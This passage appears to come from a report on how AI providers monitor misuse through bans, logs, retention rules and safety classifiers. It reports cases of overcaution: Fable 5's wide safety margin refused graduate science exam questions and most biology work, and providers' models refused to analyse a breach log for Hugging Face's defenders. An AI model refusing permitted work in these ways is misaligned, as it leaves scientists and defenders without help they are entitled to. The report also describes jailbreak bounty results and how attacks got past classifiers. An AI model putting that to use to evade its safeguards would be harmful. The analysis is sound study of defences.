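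Banned users sometimes return. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. In the GPT Store, however, few builders seemed to return after OpenAI removed their GPTs, at least under the same account.

Tips from outsiders give a glimpse of what the companies' own systems miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the investigation of a Cambodia-based scam network began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. If a company kept systematic records of such tips, it could use them to estimate its recall:

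$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{\text{reported accounts it had already flagged}}{\text{all harmful accounts that outsiders reported}}$$

If outsiders report 50 harmful accounts and the company had already flagged 30 of them, its estimated recall is about 60%. The estimate holds only if outsiders are as likely to find the accounts the company misses as the ones it catches. If both tend to notice the same clumsy operators, the true figure is lower. Neither Google's May report nor OpenAI's June report includes such an estimate. Without one, readers can't tell whether a rise in bans reflects more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

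A provider may also see only a small part of an operation it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such activity is rarely limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts tied to a Russian operation in Latin America, which it rated the most serious influence operation it had disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models.

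### Trusted access and its limits

For some work, a provider learns little from either the individual requests or their pattern. Besides the venom project, Anthropic's September report describes a researcher who used Claude to redesign several toxins. Such research can lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's classifier let most of the researcher's work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A classifier that blocked everything that might be dangerous would also have blocked a good deal of medical research.

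Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, with checks on people's institutions as well as their accounts. It would also need to retain some data to spot misuse by people it has admitted. Trusted access lets a hospital laboratory work without constant refusals and gives the provider someone to hold responsible if things go wrong.

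But checking where people work does not show what their work is for. Anthropic itself cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so they could have passed an identity check and answered every question about their intentions honestly.

Cybersecurity has a similar problem. One attacker in the September report claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. A program that admitted people based on such rewards might well have admitted the attacker.

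Attackers also target vetted access. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased Claude model. It didn't reach the model, but it had also defeated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and stockpiled the verified accounts. Identity checks make accounts more expensive to obtain, but well-funded attackers may be able to afford them.

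### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks also reduce privacy for honest users. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics, and a verified name makes those conversations much easier to trace to them after a leak or a government request. Anthropic already handles official requests that can cover the content of conversations. A provider could have another firm check the documents and pass on only the result, but that firm would still hold users' identity documents.

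Identity checks would shut out people who have no accepted document, as well as dissidents who may have good reason not to show one. Rules based on location exclude people regardless of what they do. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic's appeals figures give a rough idea of how often it bans people by mistake. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all the accounts it banned in that period. If 11% of all the bans were wrong, about 1.2 million accounts were banned by mistake. The real number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and those who register accounts in bulk can open new ones instead. But 42,000 is probably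 too low, because some wrongly banned users will not have appealed.

Checking only suspicious accounts, as Anthropic does, spares most users from handing over documents, but someone who does nothing suspicious is never checked. If both accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case had carried a verified name, OpenAI might have found the second as soon as it banned the first. To be sure of having those names, however, it would have had to verify hundreds of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

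## Logs and what providers cannot see

Account details give a provider some idea of who is using a model, but the provider needs a log to find out what that person or the model did.

### What a log holds

OpenAI separates two kinds of stored content in its API. Abuse monitoring logs help the company enforce its rules, and may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier results. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as an uploaded file. OpenAI also holds account details, billing information and usage statistics.

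An agent can leave a much longer record than a chat. In the earlier example of moving customer records, a full log would include the user's instruction, the model's reasoning, and each tool call (a request to run a command or use another program) with its result. The agent might end by reporting that the move is complete. Only the tool calls would show that it deleted the old database before checking the new one, and the reasoning might help explain why. Providers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the customer's own copy of the log may be less complete.

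Automated systems do most of the log reading. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees cannot by default read conversations retained from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and they cannot alter the record of their access. OpenAI's privacy policy (2026) allows it to share personal data with outside contractors, including safety monitoring services.

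### How long the records last

Anthropic's standard limit for storing API content is 30 days (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic clears it from its storage within the same period (*How long do you store my data?*). OpenAI lets qualifying business customers choose how long it keeps their data (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*).

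| Type of data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Gone within 30 days of deletion; up to 5 years if the user allows training | Normally gone within 30 days of deletion |
| Business chats | The customer sets the period | Qualifying customers set the period |
| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs |
| Flagged content | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |

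In 2025, Google's retention periods were longer. It kept Gemini app activity for 18 months by default, and kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them. It kept prompts and outputs from the paid Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse.

Some features have their own retention rules. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for transcripts of business users' sessions in apps such as Claude Code on their own machines, unless the employer has set a shorter one. OpenAI keeps files uploaded through its API until the customer deletes them or they expire, but keeps no abuse monitoring log of audio transcription. Classifier results can be kept longer than the text they describe. In 2024, Anthropic kept safety scores for seven years.

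The retention period limits how much of a slow operation a provider can see at once. If someone spreads $n$ requests evenly over $T$ days and the provider keeps $W$ days of records, it holds about

$$n \times \frac{W}{T}$$

of them at any time. Twelve requests over six months leave about two in a 30-day log. A flag on any of them can preserve it for longer, but that requires one request to look suspicious by itself.

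### What zero data retention leaves behind

A zero data retention contract still lets a provider check requests as they arrive. OpenAI's checks under these contracts judged each interaction separately, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). They could block an openly dangerous request but were poorly suited to spotting the split-up projects described earlier.

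Zero data retention also has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. Neither company's consumer plans qualify for zero data retention.

Customers with zero data retention can also have their data stored if they use certain features. Anthropic's code execution tool, for instance, keeps data for up to 30 days, and the API does not block these customers from using it. A developer who hasn't read the documentation could therefore store data that their employer believes nobody is storing.

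Both companies have limited zero data retention for some of their models. Anthropic's 30-day rule, introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, applies to what it calls Covered Models, which by November included Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets eligible businesses use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer and model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises advance written notice, which is fair to honest customers but would also alert anyone misusing the model.

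### Leaving the records with the customer

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's storage, entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the system looks for patterns across requests and opens a "Safety Case" when it finds one. The case contains no prompts or responses. In September, Anthropic had documented an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This attack shows why it is useful to look for patterns over a longer period.

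OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, gives the customer the full alert but gives OpenAI only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot see the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal.

This works best when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen an employee's key. If the customer is the culprit, it holds the evidence and has a strong incentive not to share it. OpenAI can still restrict the account based on the signal, but it would have less information to distinguish an attack from an authorised security test.

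These systems may also remember only part of what happened. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, describes OpenAI's implementation guide. The system saves an encrypted copy of an interaction for 30 days if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. Suppose an attacker makes $n$ requests that no classifier refers, and the rule selects each one with probability $s$. The chance that the system saves at least two, the minimum needed to see a connection between their contents, is

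$$1-(1-s)^n-ns(1-s)^{n-1}$$

At an invented sampling rate of 2%, the chance of sampling at least two of 20 requests is about 6%. A classifier would do much better if it readily referred borderline requests, which it can do because a referral doesn't interrupt the user.

Customers also have to trust that nobody at the provider can read their data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and remote attestation could provide stronger evidence of this than a written policy. Remote attestation lets a computer prove to an outsider which software it is running. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including software updates, incidents and appeals.

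### Models resold through cloud platforms

Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the choice affects who holds the logs. Amazon offers Claude through two products. Anthropic handles the data on Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon handles it on Amazon Bedrock. Google also offers one version where Anthropic handles the data and one where Google does.

The 30-day rule for Covered Models applies on all of these platforms, but on Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the records stay with the cloud company. Amazon and Google also operate Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on those services. Someone who uses Claude through both Anthropic and Bedrock therefore leaves one set of records with Anthropic and another with Amazon. Anthropic would need information from Amazon to connect the two sets the way it connected the copying campaigns.

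Private and classified networks can prevent the provider from seeing any use of its model, as with the Defense Department's copies of Claude. The customer may still keep excellent logs.

### Actions on the customer's machine

A provider that keeps every prompt and answer may still not know what an agent did, because many tools run on the customer's side. When Claude uses Anthropic's Bash tool, for example, the model writes a command, and the customer's software runs it and sends back some text.

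The provider can log the command and the returned text, but not everything that happened in between. If the command runs a script called `cleanup.sh` that is already on the customer's machine, the provider may never see its contents. The returned text might be a single line showing that the script finished, whether it deleted ten temporary files or ten thousand customer records. The customer's software could also change the command or return a false result.

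A log from the machine itself would fill much of this gap, but normally only the customer can provide one. Other services hold more of the missing information. For example, an agent can use a calendar or a company database through an MCP server, a program that connects models to outside tools. If someone else runs that server, their retention policy applies to the data it receives.

### Work spread over several providers

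Someone can research a target with one company's model, write code with another's and draft the ransom note with a third's. Each provider might then hold a complete log of its own part without recognising the crime. Keeping logs longer at any one provider would help only a little.

Providers can share information, as some did in the copying cases, but they need a reason to suspect the same person. They also have to decide how much customer data to give a competitor. A business that sends its own work to several models is in a better position because it can record all of that work in one place.

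### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. When they do, the developer receives no prompts and has no account to suspend. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but can't see whether people obey it. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

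Some monitoring may remain when a model's weights are public. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep logs and ban customers. A business that runs one privately can monitor its own agents, and done well, this may be enough to deal with misalignment. A criminal who runs the model at home has no reason to keep logs or monitor their own use.

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. In late 2026 the gap was still a matter of months. Benchmarks may understate the practical difference, and running a very large model is expensive. Still, restrictions on a closed model probably delay many kinds of misuse by only months.

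This also makes a provider's own figures harder to interpret. If stricter monitoring drives some attackers to open-weight models, the provider will detect less misuse on its service even if total misuse has not fallen.

### Studying conversations in bulk

Providers have another reason to analyse logs, which is to learn about problems they didn't know to look for. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for finding patterns in conversations without having people read them. It works in four steps:

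1. A model reads each conversation and extracts features such as its topic and language, along with a short summary that leaves out private details.
2. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, again omitting private information.
4. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad subject such as programming to a narrower one.

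Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the descriptions of the remaining clusters for personal details. On a test set of artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

When Anthropic applied Clio to one million Claude conversations, the most common uses included software development, education and business writing. Clio also helped uncover a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though no single conversation clearly broke the rules. Comparing Clio's output with the existing safety classifiers showed that the classifiers had missed some harmful material in translation requests and had wrongly flagged some people who wanted help with their CVs or with Dungeons & Dragons.

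Anthropic's threat investigators were using Clio by early 2025. The company's researchers also used it to study which work tasks people bring to Claude and, in a separate study, how often people seek emotional support from Claude. They put the share of emotional support conversations at 2.9%.

Clio's privacy protections remove some of what a safety team would most like to find. One person planning an attack from one account does not produce a cluster large enough to be kept. A description such as "questions about industrial control systems" could cover 500 students and one saboteur, and it would probably reflect only what the students asked. For safety investigations, Anthropic has also run Clio on some API traffic and restricted the results to authorised staff. It excluded certain customers with zero data retention, so clustering did not reveal their activity either.

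Clio reduces how much of users' conversations people read, but providers still need to collect them. It does little to address the concerns of users who object to any automated analysis of their chats or who fear that a court will demand the originals.

### When a court wanted the logs

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered ordinary API data and consumer chats that users had deleted, including "temporary" ones.

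The publishers argued that OpenAI was destroying potential evidence, and that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's obligation to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, and Wang formally lifted it in October. OpenAI resumed its normal deletion practices, but it had to keep the material it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

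The preservation order did not cover API customers with zero data retention, or ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. Most users were covered, and had relied on a promise of deletion that a court could suspend without asking them. OpenAI held the preserved data separately for legal purposes, so users lost privacy without any obvious gain in safety.

### How much should a provider keep?

One reason to keep less data is to protect the people in the logs, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. As with identity checks, a leak or a government request could expose what they told a chatbot. People who know a company keeps their conversations may also avoid asking for help they need. Deleting logs protects them even if the company's policy, owners or government later change.

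Some organisations have their own duties to control who sees their data. Anthropic developed its enterprise system with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries. They told Anthropic that strict rules may govern who can see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. If they add another company that holds sensitive data, they may also have to notify all their clients and change contracts.

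Stored records also help the victims of harmful use, because they let a provider trace an attack after a tip and warn the organisations affected. They can help a wrongly banned user too, since a reviewer can hardly reconsider a conversation that no longer exists. A provider that builds a better classifier can run it on old traffic to find what the previous one missed. Retention also protects business customers whose keys have been stolen, because detecting the theft may require comparing the thief's requests with normal use.

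Customer-controlled storage meets some of the needs on both sides, but somebody still has to guard the records and investigate the alerts. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that zero data retention shifts this work to the customer. A large bank can probably manage it, but a small firm with no security team may not be able to.

There is little evidence on how much retention helps. Neither company said, when announcing its new system, how many cases it had caught only because it had stored earlier conversations. Several of the campaigns described in the previous section lasted between ten days and a few weeks, which suggests that keeping full records for 30 days, and flagged material for longer, would capture much of this activity. But a provider that keeps records for about 30 days is more likely to discover campaigns shorter than that,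 so slower ones may be missing from the evidence.

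## Classifiers that block requests and answers

A classifier can prevent some misuse by blocking a request before the model answers it or by cutting off an answer partway through, whereas logs mostly help a provider investigate misuse after it has happened.

The quickest way to make a classifier is to instruct an ordinary language model to check every message. If that model is as large as the one it protects, this can roughly double the computation needed. Providers can avoid much of the extra computation by training a smaller model only for this task.

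### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The work has five steps:

1. Staff write a list of rules, called a constitution, that sorts content into harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
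2. A model with no training in refusal writes example questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model also invents new attacks.
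4. Developers train the classifiers on all of this, along with a pool of harmless text, so that they learn to leave everyday requests alone.
5. Developers choose the score at which each classifier will block.

The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one, because a classifier trained only on weapons questions and small talk might flag anything that mentions a chemical. The training examples are synthetic, so developers can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data.

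Classifying outputs is harder than classifying inputs because chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier produces a new score after every token. In training, the label describes the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict from the opening whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer, though the user may already have read the beginning.

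To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the refusal rate on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

### What the first version stopped

Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Someone building a weapon would probably need many answers, which gives a safeguard many chances to stop them, but a universal jailbreak removes that advantage.

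Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so testers need to examine the surrounding system as well as the classifier.

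The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable. For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, Anthropic expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

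Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a net increase of about 19 refusals, which is too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Four participants then got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had some advantages over real attackers, including an automatic grader that showed them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. But testers had attacked the prototype for a similar number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak,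 so a few thousand hours without finding one is weak evidence that none exists.

### A cheap check on everything, then a costly one

Further testing found attacks that got past the classifiers because one read only the request and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers' attempts exposed serious weaknesses less than half as often as with the old pair, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

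The researchers then reduced the cost with a cascade, a light check followed by a more intensive one. If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of what the second classifier would have used to check everything. The first classifier can flag harmless exchanges fairly often because it only sends them for a second check and doesn't refuse anyone.

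The final version uses a probe for the first check. The probe uses numbers the model has already computed, so $c_1$ is close to zero. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which gives an average compute of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues measured the same eightfold reduction. In the second stage, the system combines the scores from the probe and the text classifier, giving slightly more weight to the probe. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

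| | Original pair, rebuilt | Exchange classifier | First cascade | Cascade with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, relative to the original pair | 100% | 150% | 28% | 3.5% |
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 2 in 226,000 | 5 in 569,000 | 1 in 198,000 |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak.

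The clearest improvement is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this overstates the improvement because the 0.38% came from a small sample and a different set of rules. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused 0.073% of traffic. Against that figure, the drop is about a third, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

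The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the original pair, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. These counts don't show whether the exchange classifier or either cascade is more robust than the others. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

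### Probes that read Gemini's activations

When Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, it found that probes trained on short prompts failed badly on long ones. This is a problem because Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains why the probes failed and tests several remedies.

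As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which changes from layer to layer. The probe takes the activations from one layer near the middle of the model and calculates a score for each token. It then has to combine all these scores into one. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by a learned set of weights $w$ and takes the average over all $n$ tokens:

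$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Averaging works acceptably for short prompts. But if a 50-token request for an attack is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the request makes up less than 0.01% of the average. In tests of this kind, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give more weight to relevant tokens, still missed 88%.

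The preferred design calculates a weighted average for each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute the signal, and the miss rate fell to 3%.

Taking the highest score creates a risk of its own, because a long prompt offers many chances for a false alarm. Suppose each run of tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe by accident. With 900,000 independent runs, a harmless prompt would set it off

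$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 59\%$$

of the time. One of the designs that Kramár and colleagues tried wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The preferred design flagged 1.2%.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem, with a miss rate of 1.3%, but took 22 times the computing resources. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. Its best design performed about as well as the one the researchers preferred.

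| Test | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
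| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The new design fixed the problem with length, but other differences between training data and real use remained. The preferred probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text classifier used for comparison, missed about half as many in both tests. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They also suspect that some of the errors come from mislabelled examples.

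The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes its weaknesses easier to accept. The two can also be combined in a cascade, where the probe's result stands if its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the remaining prompts. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, on a measure that weights the different tests. A cheaper setting, at around a fiftieth of the cost of Flash, still made fewer errors than Flash. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the saving is far too large to be noise. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

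### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that letting a harmful request through costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and blocking a harmless one costs $C_{\text{block}}$. Blocking does less expected damage than answering when the probability that the request is harmful exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If letting something harmful through is ten times as bad as blocking something harmless, the provider should block anything with more than a 9% chance of being harmful. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and nearly everything the provider blocks just above that threshold will be harmless.

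To limit false alarms for ordinary users, Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold using a weighted sum of error rates. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. Even so, most flags would be false. If 100 prompts in a million were attacks and all the prompts were short, the rates in the table imply that the preferred probe would catch about 91 attacks and wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, a precision of 1.3%. The probe's flags would therefore be a good way to select prompts for closer review, but a poor basis for refusing requests.

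When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose instead to block more requests that it believed were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks whose risk the classifier slightly underestimates. It also means that a minor jailbreak may unlock only something in the margin, such as routine security work. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. A company executive called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

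The margin affected a small share of use. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of sessions switched to a weaker model. The effect on scientists was much larger. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% on the questions it answered, but 56% if refusals counted as failures. These were exam questions, so blocking them was almost certainly a mistake.

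Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked. It then rewrote the rules in the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about their lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

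Retraining, unlike moving a threshold, can reduce both kinds of error at once. The August update may have done that. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research with both harmful and legitimate uses, but it gave no figure for recall. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

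Pressure after a single bypass can push the threshold the other way, as happened in June. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, programmers are interrupted more often for little gain in security, although the new classifier did help bring the model back into use. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, also has a wide margin for cybersecurity. Anthropic says it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but still triggers more often than Claude Opus 5.

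Anthropic at first gave Fable 5 some safeguards that users could not see, then apologised and made them visible. Users can report mistakes more easily when they can see the safeguard that made them. But in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

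### When the defenders were refused

In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and malicious code.

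*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. According to an article by the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf, which 鲍 summarises in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, the team's analysis tool relied on Claude Code. The team switched to a version of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials in it, never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

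A different threshold probably would not have solved this, because the logs did contain attack code, and an attacker who wanted help improving that code could have pasted in the same text. Fable 5's practice of handing blocked requests to an Opus model would not have helped either, because Opus also blocked them. The provider needed to know who was asking, which is what trusted access is for. But a company has no time to apply during a break-in, so it would need to have enrolled beforehand. Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready to run in-house before an incident.

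The case quickly led to an argument about policy. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Delangue's business depends on open models. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, which said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

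Sacks's point is strongest where an open-weight model is about as capable as the closed one. Forlini notes reports that GLM 5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8, so if Opus refused to help an attacker with a log like this one, the attacker had an alternative, as Hugging Face did. The point is much weaker for abilities that only the strongest closed models have. One blocked investigation also does not show how many attacks the same safeguards stopped. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost. It had the hardware and skill to run a large model, but a hospital or a small firm might have been unable to continue its investigation.

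### Which harms get the most coverage

Most of the detailed test results concern a few subjects. Anthropic's bounty programs covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's main tests covered cyberattacks. Fable 5's classifiers divert requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. A refusal rate of 0.05% on weapons does not measure how well a provider catches fraud or harassment.

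Classifiers cover biology most heavily because the worst outcome is catastrophic and the text of a request often doesn't show what it is for. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not get elsewhere. Yet scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. In the formula above, $C_{\text{miss}}$ is enormous, so Anthropic is willing to block many researchers to stop a few dangerous people. A mistaken block also does less harm when a weaker model answers the request instead.

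Cybersecurity requires a harder compromise. Anthropic said in June that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. But harmful requests look very much like defensive security work and somewhat like ordinary programming, a main use of these models. Blocking the whole subject would make the models much less useful. Anthropic therefore allows some low-risk defensive work, which means attackers will get some useful help.

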